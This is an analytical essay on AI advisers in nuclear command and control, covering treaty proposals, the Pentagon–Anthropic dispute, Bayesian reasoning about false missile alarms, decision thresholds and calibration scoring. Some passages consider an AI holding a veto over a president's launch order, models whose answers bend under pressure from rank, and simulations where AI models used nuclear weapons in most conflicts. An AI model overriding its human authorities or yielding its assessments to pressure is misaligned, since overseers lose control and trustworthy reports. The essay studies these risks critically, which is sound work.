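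In July 2026 a conference at the Vatican called for a treaty. According to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026), more than 200 people attended, including Nobel laureates and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), would prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It does not define "reckless" or ban AI advice. It rules out letting an automated system make the final decision to launch, which no government has proposed.

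Lin doubts that any agreement of this sort could work between rivals. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not what software a command centre is running, and code with a disguised purpose could fool even an inspector inside the building. He concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". This is a serious problem for a treaty or a mutual moratorium, but less so for restraint that a country wants for its own safety, since a government has little reason to cheat on a precaution against its own false alarms.

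One such precaution is a fail-safe review, an independent, periodic examination of nuclear weapons and the systems around them for ways the weapons could be used by accident, by misjudgment or without authority. Williams, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new review because of AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment mostly behaves as its designers intended and that engineers can test it adequately, but she argues that both assumptions may fail for AI. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, John Shanahan, the retired general who first headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wants a similar examination to cover conventional sensors, intelligence systems and office networks too. That would presumably have identified the route that the false report on the Chinese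 ship took.

An article in War on the Rocks, a security policy magazine, proposes that reviewers enforce a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. An advantage of this limit is that it would apply whether or not a human is in the loop. But nobody could measure such a small probability directly, and an estimate would rely on the same kind of modelling that the review was supposed to check.

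### Reporting only

Whether to fire nuclear weapons after warning of an attack depends on how likely it is that the attack is real and on the *decision threshold*, which is how likely it would have to be before firing was better than waiting. Sensor data can help estimate the probability, but it can't set the threshold, which depends on how many deaths to risk by wrongly firing or wrongly waiting. An adviser that only reports would state the evidence, a probability and the known faults, and leave the threshold to the person with the authority to set it.

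None of the main participants in the debate states this view in full, but several come close. Lin lists conditions that make a use of AI less risky, including that people have time to review the output and can check it against what really happened. He therefore considers AI better suited to problems with measurable answers than to recommending a course of action, and he regards judging an enemy's intent as especially risky. This suggests he would prefer an adviser that reports to one that recommends, though he might well want neither at minute nine, when there is no time to review anything.

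Mineiro's case also fits this view, because she wants machines to classify incoming objects and work out their flight paths so that the president has more time to think about consequences. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025) quotes her as saying that computers should do "what computers do best". *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) adds that AI might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks in early warning, because it can process far more data than a person can under pressure. But Mineiro would have AI do much more than report. She accepted it nearly everywhere in nuclear command except in releasing weapons automatically, though she admitted to exaggerating a little for the sake of the debate.

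A reporting adviser's usefulness depends on which data it receives. Lin claims that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the November 1979 alarm for a real attack, because a realistic training tape would contain everything the sensors would show in a real attack. The claim follows the newspaper account of that morning, and it holds only for an AI that read nothing but NORAD's corrupted display. An AI connected to the sensors themselves would have had the evidence it needed to recognize the false alarm.

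Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, shows how easily reporting can turn into recommending. Peters, who works at the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants models to estimate how an enemy would respond to an American strike. In his example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 per cent of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among others, and humans would still decide.

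Nobody could check those percentages, since the events have never happened. Peters would also have the model calculate which nuclear option was most likely to end the war. An officer who receives a ranked list of options has received a recommendation, even if it isn't labeled as one. Peters argues that if AI can predict enemy reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That may be true, but the main question is whether AI can predict them better.

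Critics of reporting tend to object to the use of a bare probability. The Irregular Warfare Center imagines a senior official who hears that a launch is 94 per cent probable, from a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. Petrov could overrule his console because he knew how the satellites worked and how they might fail. The official doesn't know this about the model, and such a high probability encourages action. A good report would include the system's known faults, but on a hurried conference call a percentage is easier to pass on than a warning that sensors can mistake sunlight on clouds for a launch.

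### Leaning towards delay

Those who favour delay argue that a president can make up for waiting during a real attack, but not for launching on a false alarm. By waiting, the country might lose its silo missiles, but its submarines could still retaliate. Launching early would not stop warheads already in flight. On this view, the adviser should recommend waiting unless there is independent confirmation of an attack. The strength of the argument depends on the probabilities and on how sure one can be that the submarines will receive their orders.

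Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, comes closest to stating this view outright. He observes that warning systems already process data quickly and that AI would probably make them only slightly faster. The physicist Richard Garwin had complained that the system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". Sankaran therefore proposes building an algorithm that would instead produce the case that no attack is happening, to counter everyone's fear that one is.

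Sankaran's role models are two men who chose restraint in 1983 without good evidence, Petrov and Leonard Perroots. Perroots, an American general, saw parts of the Soviet forces go on alert during a NATO exercise that November and recommended not raising American readiness in response. A declassified review later called this a "fortuitous, if ill-informed" decision. Sankaran wants an algorithm that could supply the evidence both men lacked.

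He suggests training it on past false alarms. That is sensible, but a model trained only on false alarms would learn to treat every alarm as false. Engineers could add data from real missile tests, which would at least teach it what a launch looks like. Similarly, the president learns nothing from an adviser that would say "wait" whatever the sensors showed. For its advice to be informative, the adviser must be able to report that confirmation has arrived and that its reason for waiting no longer applies.

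A stronger proposal would let an AI check or veto escalation but never start it. This is attractive because a fault in the AI could prevent a launch but could not cause one. The closest public proposal is Kimball's, in July 2026 remarks published by the Arms Control Association. He wants automated "tripwires" or "firebreaks" that block any step towards nuclear use unless a human approves it. Warning software would have no physical connection to launch authority, and AI would not choose targets. In a later article, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) asks nuclear-armed states to start technical talks on firebreaks.

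Kimball's firebreaks would restrain machines, but a president could still order a launch. An AI with a true veto could restrain the president too, for instance by refusing to pass on an order until a second type of sensor had confirmed the attack. Mineiro described the standard that nuclear forces try to meet as "always/never," meaning that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and never otherwise. A veto would strengthen the "never" half of that standard but make it less certain that the weapons would work when ordered. An enemy who found a way to trigger the veto could disable the country's nuclear forces without attacking them. An AI with a veto would also no longer be an adviser, since it would have the power to act.

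A milder version is an adviser that may object to a launch but may never recommend one. Its weakness is that if the AI is supposed to object to doubtful launches and raises no objection, everyone on the call will take its silence as approval. Sankaran welcomes something like this, because he thinks the algorithm could reassure leaders that their course of action was "valid and justified". So a tool he designed to hold leaders back might, in a crisis, help them to go ahead.

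Others support delay without proposing an adviser to recommend it. The Nobel assembly asked states to extend decision time and move away from launch on warning. Gryazin, in *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, wants measures that "deliberately reintroduce time" into nuclear decisions. These proposals would change the weapons and the plans for using them, and we can only infer that their supporters would also want an adviser that favors delay. The changes would arguably do more good than the adviser, because a president without a 25-minute deadline has less need for advice to wait.

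Delay puts more than the silos at risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that if AI slows American decisions, the United States could lose the initiative to its adversary, although it also sees a benefit in systems that challenge leaders' assumptions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objects instead that even an option an AI calculates to be less escalatory may lead to catastrophe. In 1983 doing nothing seemed to be the cautious choice, but in a crisis with several moves available, it may be much harder to tell which one is cautious.

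### Serving the decision-maker's doctrine

The last view objects to the developer building in any preference for acting or waiting. An elected president's government decides how much risk to run and writes that into nuclear doctrine. If the unelected engineers who train the model build in a preference for waiting, they have changed the country's nuclear policy without telling the public, and perhaps without telling the president. Commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. On this view, the adviser should apply the government's threshold, even if the developer disagrees with it.

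A second argument concerns deterrence. A threat to retaliate works only if the enemy believes it. A rival that learned the president's adviser always recommended delay might hope to destroy the country's missile silos before it responded. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats can be more credible because they reduce human control, which it calls troubling for crisis stability. The experiments concern machines that threaten to fire, so they provide little direct evidence about machines that advise. Maness replies that "deterrence relies on credibility, not speed". A country with submarines that can survive an attack can make a credible threat without having to retaliate quickly.

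One difficulty for this view is that doctrine itself has sometimes been dangerous. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, prevailing doctrine in 1983 held that an incoming attack probably called for immediate retaliation, and it is "anyone's guess" whether an AI would have been as prudent as Petrov. An adviser that followed Petrov's instructions, which gave priority to the computer, would probably have confirmed the attack. American doctrine leaves the choice open, so an adviser that followed it would not automatically press for a launch. Defenders of this view can also argue that governments should change a dangerous doctrine in peacetime, when officials have time to debate it.

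Another problem is that a model without a deliberate lean may still have an accidental one. Peters cites a King's College London study in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated conflicts. Fighting a simulated war is different from advising a president, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a model with no deliberate lean is neutral. Someone, probably the developer, would have to measure the lean and correct it.

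Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is the clearest spokesman for the principle. He says the government, not companies, should decide how the military uses AI. He has not said publicly that an AI should recommend nuclear retaliation when doctrine calls for it; that is an inference from his view. The Pentagon says its policy is to keep a human in the loop on every decision to use nuclear weapons.

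### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the incoming missile

Michael's principle conflicted with the limits set by Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, in a dispute over military use. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for intelligence analysis and planning, but not for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. During the negotiations, Michael asked what would happen if a missile were on its way to the United States.

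Accounts of that conversation conflict. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates it to early December 2025. In its scenario, hypersonic missiles are heading for American soil, and the question is whether Anthropic would refuse to let Claude help stop them because of its rule on autonomous weapons. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes an intercontinental missile and dates the meeting to January 2026. In that account, a defence official characterised the answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out."

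Anthropic denies that Amodei said this and calls the account "patently false". It says that every version of the contract language it proposed would have permitted missile defence. Michael partly supported this in a March 2026 podcast interview, reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He described a scenario with 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and recalled Anthropic replying that it would make an exception. So the company did offer one at some point. Whether Amodei first suggested a phone call is still disputed, and the only evidence is the two sides' conflicting accounts.

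All three versions concern shooting a missile down, not firing nuclear weapons back, although news reports about a "nuclear attack" make the two easy to confuse. The argument for delay reverses for interception, because firing at a false target probably wastes an expensive weapon, while holding fire during a real attack may let a city be destroyed. Michael called autonomous interception low-risk because it happens in space and the target is "something that's trying to get you". Someone could agree with him and still want an adviser to recommend waiting before any retaliation.

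Anthropic does not clearly hold the view that an adviser should lean towards delay either. Amodei's stated reason for the weapons limit was that current models are not reliable enough, which is closer to Scharre's argument, applied to machines that act. If Amodei did suggest the disputed phone call, he was proposing a crude form of delay at the point where delay would do the most harm. Anthropic has also said in its own defence that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", which is most of what Michael wanted it to say.

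The main dispute was over who may write the limits. Michael said he presented several scenarios, including a drone swarm, and received an exception for each. "Exceptions doesn't work," he concluded, because he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. He wanted a supplier "who's not going to wig out in the middle". *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's limits were partly in its contract and partly in safeguards built into Claude. Michael also attacked the document in which Anthropic publishes the values it trains into the model, calling it an attempt to "impose on Americans their corporate laws".

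He has a point about exceptions, because a list of permitted uses will have gaps, and an officer may discover one with 90 seconds left. But if nobody can foresee how the military will use AI, a promise to allow everything lawful also covers uses whose safety nobody has examined. The Pentagon accepts some fixed limits, such as keeping a human in the loop for nuclear use, but it objects to a company setting them. *Lawfare*, a legal publication that Albergotti quotes, suggested that Congress should decide this, rather than the two sides through "bilateral haggling".

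The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February 2026, and Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. By early March the Pentagon had formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic said it would sue. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

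Those terms would do little to settle how a nuclear adviser should behave. American doctrine permits both firing and waiting, so an adviser that favored either one could be lawful, and somebody would still have to choose which it should favor.

### Four factual questions

Part of this disagreement is political, and no experiment can settle whether a company or a government should decide how much risk is acceptable. But much of it depends on facts that people can investigate.

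What the adviser should do depends partly on the risk of waiting. If enough weapons and commanders would survive an attack, leaning towards delay adds little risk and could prevent a war. If waiting could leave a country unable to retaliate, serving a doctrine of prompt launch looks more reasonable. The answer may therefore differ between countries. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments to accept riskier automation if they fear losing their ability to retaliate, so the states with the least time to check an alarm may also be the most tempted to let a machine assess it.

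The case for reporting depends heavily on whether the model can accurately report its uncertainty and detect a failed sensor. An adviser that reports 94 per cent confidence when it should report 30 is worse than no adviser, and in that case Scharre is right to exclude it.

Everyone who would let the adviser speak needs it to stay firm under pressure. A model might give a careful answer at minute five and a different one at minute nine, after a general has asked the same question three times. If rank and deadlines can change its answer without new evidence, a built-in lean towards delay would disappear when the president needed it. A model designed to follow military doctrine would be no safer, because an impatient officer could talk it into misreading the doctrine.

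Finally, the effect of the advice depends on how presidents respond to it. If they tend to follow whatever number they hear, an adviser that only reports is in practice making the decision. But always leaning towards waiting may achieve nothing, because presidents who know about the lean may discount it.

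## How likely an attack is, given an alarm, and when waiting is worth it

When an alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is real depends on how good the detector is and how rare attacks are, as with the smoke detector and the toast. Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century rule for revising probabilities, combines the two. An adviser that tells the president "I put the chance of a real attack at 20 per cent" needs both pieces of information, because a sensor reading alone can't provide that number.

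### What one alarm proves

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. The *prior odds* are the base rate expressed as odds. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the alarm if there is an attack divided by its probability if there is none.

When an alarm sounds, either the system has detected a real attack or it has made a mistake. The probability of a detected attack is the base rate multiplied by the chance that a real attack sets off the alarm. The probability of a mistake is the chance of no attack multiplied by the chance of a false alarm. Dividing the probability of a detected attack by the probability of a mistake gives the *posterior odds*, the odds after the alarm:

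posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate, that an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of starting in any given hour, or about one attack in 114 years. Satellites detect 99 per cent of real attacks but also produce two serious false alarms a year. A million hours would then contain, on average, one attack and 228 false alarms, so an alarm has about a 0.4 per cent chance of being real. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by the chance of a false alarm in a given hour (2 in 8,760), or about 4,300. That makes the satellites a very good detector, but attacks are so rare that nearly all alarms are still false.

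Now suppose a crisis makes an attack a hundred times more likely, raising the chance to one in 10,000 each hour. Over 13 days, roughly the length of the Cuban missile crisis, that adds up to a 3 per cent chance of attack. The same alarm from the same satellites now has about a 30 per cent chance of being real.

Estimating the chance that an alarm signals a real attack requires judging how likely an attack was before the alarm, which depends on politics and intent. This is awkward for people who want the adviser only to report, because Lin considers judging intent an especially risky task for AI. The adviser could instead show how the estimate changes with the assumption: "In a normal week, this alarm would mean a less than 1 per cent chance of an attack. If you think the crisis had made an attack a hundred times more likely before the alarm, the chance is now about 30 per cent."

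### What a second sensor adds

Suppose radar detects 95 per cent of real attacks once the missiles are in view, and has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting missiles that are not there during a false satellite alarm. If the radar reports missiles, the likelihood ratio is 950, and the crisis probability rises from 30 to 99.8 per cent. If the radar reports nothing by the time missiles should be in view, the probability falls to about 2 per cent, because the radar would miss only 5 per cent of real attacks but report nothing during nearly every false alarm.

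| Evidence | Likelihood ratio of the new evidence | Chance of attack, quiet period | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm alone | 4,300 | 0.4% | 30% |
| Alarm, then radar reports missiles | 950 | 80% | 99.8% |
| Alarm, radar silent when it should see missiles | 0.05 | 0.02% | 2% |
| Alarm, radar silent, missiles still below the horizon | 1 | 0.4% | 30% |
| Alarm, then a second display with a shared fault | 1 | 0.4% | 30% |

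Even with both sensors in agreement, one alarm in five would be false in a quiet period.

Radar silence is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1) while any missiles would still be below the horizon, as in Petrov's case. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, puts radar detection at between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch, somewhat earlier than most accounts do. The time depends on the flight path, and a missile on an unusually low path stays hidden longer. Between those times, silence is weak evidence. If half the plausible flight paths would already be in view, it lowers the crisis probability only from 30 to about 19 per cent. An adviser that reports "radar shows nothing" should therefore also say when the radar should have shown something and whether it is working.

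A second display that shares the first one's fault adds no evidence, as on 3 June 1980. When equipment is only partly shared, the evidence is harder to judge. If there is just a 10 per cent chance that the fault behind the satellite alarm has also corrupted the radar report, agreement between them raises the probability of a crisis to about 80 per cent, not 99.8. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018) summarises Carter's 1987 argument that separate sensors are very unlikely to err together by chance, but that if they share a way of failing, the system "may defeat itself".

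Two sensors can also confirm a real launch that isn't an attack, such as the Soviet missile tests that Odom reported in March 1980 or the Norwegian rocket of 1995. In those cases only further tracking could show whether the launch was an attack.

NORAD's Cold War rules made a related mistake possible. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, political tension and one faulty satellite could have met that standard. But tension should only raise the prior odds of an attack. In the illustrative case, that brings the probability of an attack, given an alarm, to 30 per cent, far less than independent confirmation would justify. An adviser trained on those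 rules would learn to treat tension as independent confirmation, like a radar detection.

China may have less evidence to check an alarm against. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom judge that China's early-warning posture probably does not require two types of sensor to agree, and they describe Chinese optimism that AI can tell real signals from false ones. Better software could reduce false alarms from a satellite, but it could not provide radar confirmation of an attack.

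### How often the alarms were false

The illustrative rate of two serious false alarms a year comes from the worst years on record. Marsh obtained these counts from NORAD:

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
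| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

A widely repeated figure of 20,784 false warnings between 1977 and 1984 appears to be the total number of routine conferences in those years. Most of them were nothing like a false report of war. From 1977 to 1983, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats and only six threat assessment conferences. Marsh attributes the growing number of conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling them, so the counts partly measure how readily officers called a conference.

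Even the six serious cases had different causes. Some were computer faults, which fits Marsh's statement that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in any of the six. But the March 1980 case involved real missiles, and the October 1979 alarm over the falling rocket body came from a radar in Oregon, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

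Researchers have drawn very different conclusions from these numbers. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated in *Accidental Nuclear War* that if the superpowers fired on the first warning, about half of all lengthy crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Marsh calculated that a country that waited for warnings from both satellites and radar would face two overlapping false alarms about once in 19,467 years.

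The gap comes mostly from the policy each assumed. Both policies are forms of launch on warning, but Marsh's requires a second type of sensor. The data also differ. Marsh assumed one serious false alarm a year, in line with the six threat assessment conferences, and calculated the chance that another would follow within 27 minutes. Marsh notes that an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey counted every conference on a possible threat. At the 1983 rate of 255 a year, two of those conferences would fall within 27 minutes of each other about three times a year, though officers resolved most of them in far less than 27 minutes.

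Marsh's figure of 19,467 years also depends on the two alarms being independent. If there were one serious false alarm a year, and one in a hundred came from a fault that affected both sensors, a double false alarm would happen about once a century. The calculation shows how much independent confirmation helps, but it is of little use as a forecast because nobody knows how many faults the sensors share.

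There are no comparable public figures for today, so an adviser that assumed the false-alarm rate of 1980 would be guessing. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 Strategic Command document, which states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". The document treats the balance between detecting events and avoiding such reports as adjustable. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders deliberately accept more false reports in exchange for speed, and the same satellites serve the nuclear warning system. Hayes notes that an uneventful shift at the main satellite warning base involves perhaps six to 20 launches, whereas armies in recent wars may fire hundreds of missiles in a day.

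### The decision threshold

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't settle whether to fire. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. If there is no attack, firing causes a loss, L_false, which is a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. If the attack is real, holding fire until impact causes a loss, L_miss. The expected loss from firing is (1 − p) × L_false, and the expected loss from holding fire is p × L_miss. Firing is better only when p × L_miss is larger than (1 − p) × L_false, which rearranges to:

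p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. L_miss includes only the extra loss from not firing before impact: mostly silo missiles, possibly the ability to order any reply, and perhaps the chance to disrupt a second wave, which Marsh considered important. It is easy to get the threshold wrong by counting all the harm of a nuclear attack in L_miss, but firing back cannot save the people those warheads will kill. A president who saw no point in killing millions of people after deterrence had failed might set L_miss at zero, and would then never fire on a warning.

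If a mistaken war is 100 times as bad as losing the chance to fire first, firing makes sense only when the probability of a real attack is above 99 per cent, and if the two are equally bad, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. In the crisis example, the probability of an attack after a lone satellite alarm is 30 per cent. Firing then makes sense only if failing to fire in time is more than twice as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake, and it is hard to imagine anyone defending that view for a country with missile submarines at sea. At 99.8 per cent, firing makes sense if a mistaken war is less than about 400 times as bad as failing to fire in time, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it is.

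Submarines that can survive an attack reduce L_miss and so raise the threshold. Fear of a strike on the leadership lowers the threshold, because L_miss would be much larger if an enemy destroyed the chain of command. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reports a conclusion from the literature that an enemy could not do this to the United States, because enough of the command system would survive to ensure massive retaliation, "even if delayed". A country with fewer submarines or weaker communications could not be as confident of retaliating.

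In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) estimated the probabilities of both kinds of error, an accidental strike and an inability to respond, under four American policies ranging from waiting for the first impact to launching on warning. They then examined the tradeoff between the two. They called their analysis of how well retaliatory forces would survive "very crude". This is an important weakness because L_miss depends on that survival, but a public study could hardly have done much better.

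### The value of waiting

The threshold is based on a comparison between firing now and not firing before impact. For part of the flight, it is also possible to wait a few minutes for the radar before deciding.

A president who thinks that failing to fire in time is three times as bad as starting a war by mistake has an unusually low threshold of 25 per cent, and in the crisis example would fire on the satellite alarm alone. If a mistaken war counts as a loss of 1 and a failure to fire in time as a loss of 3, firing at once has an expected loss of 0.70, because there is a 70 per cent chance that the alarm is false. If the president waits and fires only if the radar detects missiles, the expected loss falls to under 0.05, about a fifteenth as much. The chance that the radar misses a real attack contributes 0.30 × 0.05 × 3, or 0.045, and the chance that it gives a false report contributes less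 than 0.001.

So waiting can be right even for someone who would otherwise fire. In this example, it is right unless the delay loses about three-quarters of what prompt firing would have saved. But waiting only helps if evidence that could change the decision will arrive before the deadline.

Whether there is time to wait for a second sensor depends on where the missiles come from. *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) puts the most likely decision time for an American president facing intercontinental missiles at about 20 minutes if one type of sensor is enough, and 15 if the country waits for two. For Russia the figures are 16 and 11. These times are longer than the six to ten minutes in most accounts, but comparing them shows that waiting for a second sensor takes up about five minutes. Against a missile from a nearby submarine,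 an American president has about three minutes with one sensor and effectively none with two. Waiting for radar then means giving up the chance to fire before impact, so the president must again compare p with the threshold.

Governments can gain some of that time in advance by keeping their missile submarines farther from the other country's coast. Barrett and colleagues modelled keeping them far enough away that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. In the model, the median yearly risk of a mistaken launch by either country fell from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent if one country did this, and to 0.3 per cent if both did. The other country would have to believe that the submarines were staying that far away, and submarines are hard to inspect.

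### Pearl Harbor

An adviser that has learned all this could become too ready to explain alarms away. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two US Army radar operators on the north coast of Oahu, Hawaii, detected a large formation of aircraft more than 100 miles away. It was the biggest contact they had ever seen, and they phoned to report it. The officer who took the call knew that some American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry about it. Japanese aircraft reached Pearl Harbor less than an hour later.

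The officer had reasons to dismiss the alarm. Nearly every contact on that radar had been friendly, and he had a specific innocent explanation for this one, a flight of about a dozen bombers. But a flight that size would not normally produce the largest contact the operators had ever seen. Washington had also sent Hawaii's commanders a war warning ten days before, so the peacetime base rate no longer applied. An adviser that attributes an alarm to a known cause should check that the cause would produce this particular alarm.

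Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, analyse a different clue from the same attack. They argue that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time. Ships on ordinary duty transmit, so silence was more probable if the fleet was hiding. Silence can also point towards safety, as when radar shows nothing during a missile alarm. Its meaning depends on how likely the silence would be if there were an attack and how likely if there were not.

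In their model, an analyst repeatedly chooses between alerting a superior now and waiting for another signal. The choice depends on what later signals might reveal and how much lead time the response needs. A false alert does modest harm, such as lost training, while a late one can be disastrous. Alerting people is therefore justified at a much lower probability of attack than firing is. If a needless alert is a thousandth as harmful as a missed attack, the threshold for alerting is about 0.1 per cent, so even the illustrative quiet-period alarm, with a 0.4 per cent chance of an attack, would justify an alert.

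Pearl Harbor is a good argument for waking people up and starting the bombers' engines on thin evidence, but not for firing nuclear missiles. People often use it to justify both. In a nuclear crisis, the other side may react to an alert, so the alert can do more harm than lost training and should require stronger evidence.

### A base rate nobody has observed

All these percentages start from a base rate that nobody has measured, and Bayes' theorem can only revise that rate, not supply it. *What Are the Odds* (2013) says there is little data on the probability of nuclear war because none has happened, and recommends Bayesian reasoning for that reason. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that with so little evidence, the resulting figures may be "fuzzy".

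Barrett and colleagues estimated a related probability, the yearly chance that the United States or Russia launches because of a false alarm. They combined the NORAD counts with estimates of how often crises occur and how leaders would react. Their median was 0.9 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 7 per cent. They had no cases showing how likely a leader in a crisis would be to fire on a convincing false alarm, so they let that probability take any value from 0 to 1. They also calculated that 37 years without such a war would statistically rule out only a yearly risk above about 8 per cent.

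Even if we apply that 8 per cent to attacks in general, a lone satellite alarm in a quiet period means only about a 4 per cent chance of attack, which is clearly too low to fire on even without an exact base rate. A crisis is harder to judge. If the hourly chance of attack could be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the same alarm means a chance of attack anywhere from 4 to 81 per cent. Independent confirmation narrows that range to between about 98 and just under 100 per cent. The base rate therefore matters most when the evidence is weakest, as it is in the first ten minutes.

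Crises also tend to produce more false alarms, because forces move, officers look harder for trouble, and each side's sensors pick up the other's precautions. If a crisis makes attacks a hundred times more likely and false alarms ten times more common, the chance that the lone alarm signals a real attack is about 4 per cent, not 30. If both rise a hundredfold, the chance is 0.4 per cent, the same as in peacetime. NORAD's procedures alone could raise the false-alarm rate. Barrett and colleagues report that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it. That is reasonable if sensors rarely fail by accident, but otherwise ordinary breakdowns become false alarms.

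### An enemy that knows about the delay

The threshold formula takes the probability of attack as given, but the deterrence objection to delay is that a known policy of waiting could raise that probability. If the policy invites an attack that deterrence would have prevented, the loss is the whole war, not just L_miss. The formula is sound for a president during an alarm, since nothing done in those minutes can deter missiles that have already been launched. A government choosing a policy in peacetime, or a developer choosing how an adviser will behave in every future crisis, also has to account for the effect on deterrence.

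According to a Hudson Institute analysis, measures that reduce the risk of deliberate nuclear use can increase the risk of accidents, and vice versa. American governments have mostly worried about deliberate use. Successive administrations kept the option of prompt launch despite frequent criticism of the danger of accidents, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues instead that prompt launch adds significant risk with "no appreciable benefits to national security".

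How much waiting would encourage a deliberate attack matters more than whether it would encourage one at all. Suppose waiting removed half of the 0.9 per cent yearly risk of mistaken war that Barrett and colleagues estimated. If a deliberate war and a mistaken one are equally bad, waiting would do more harm than good only if it raised the yearly chance of deliberate attack by more than about half a percentage point. An increase that large seems implausible if the waiting country's submarines could still retaliate, but less so if its forces might not survive. Nobody has data on how large the increase would be.

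An enemy could also exploit the details of a known rule. If the president always waits for radar, the enemy might attack the radars first or fire from submarines so close that radar evidence comes too late. An adviser would then need to treat a destroyed radar very differently from a working one that detects nothing.

Barrett and colleagues modelled a proposal by the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig, under which each country takes its forces off high alert part of the time without revealing when, so an attacker could never be sure of choosing a moment when the other's forces were off alert. With both countries off alert half the time, the modelled risk of a mistaken launch fell by roughly half. Barrett and colleagues warned that one country might learn to detect the other's alert level first, and so be more tempted to attack than before.

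## Whether a model can state its uncertainty and recognise a faulty sensor

The probabilities used so far were illustrations. In a real crisis, an adviser would have to produce its own well-calibrated probabilities. It would also have to notice when a sensor or data line had failed, because a careful calculation from bad data still gives a wrong answer. The best recent models do fairly well on tests of both abilities, but none of the tests closely resembles a missile alarm.

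### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose three advisers each assess the same ten alarms in an exercise, and two of the alarms represent real attacks. Researchers have two common ways to score the advisers' probabilities.

*Binned error*, usually called expected calibration error, sorts the forecasts into groups, or bins, by stated probability. In each bin it compares the average stated probability with the share of alarms that were real. It then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

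binned error = sum over all bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × |average stated probability − share that were real|

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It takes the difference between each stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a false alarm, and squares it:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Zero is a perfect result on both.

| Adviser | Stated chance of attack | Binned error | Brier score |
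|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for all ten alarms | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 90% for the two attacks, 10% for the rest | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| C | 90% for all ten alarms | 0.70 | 0.65 |

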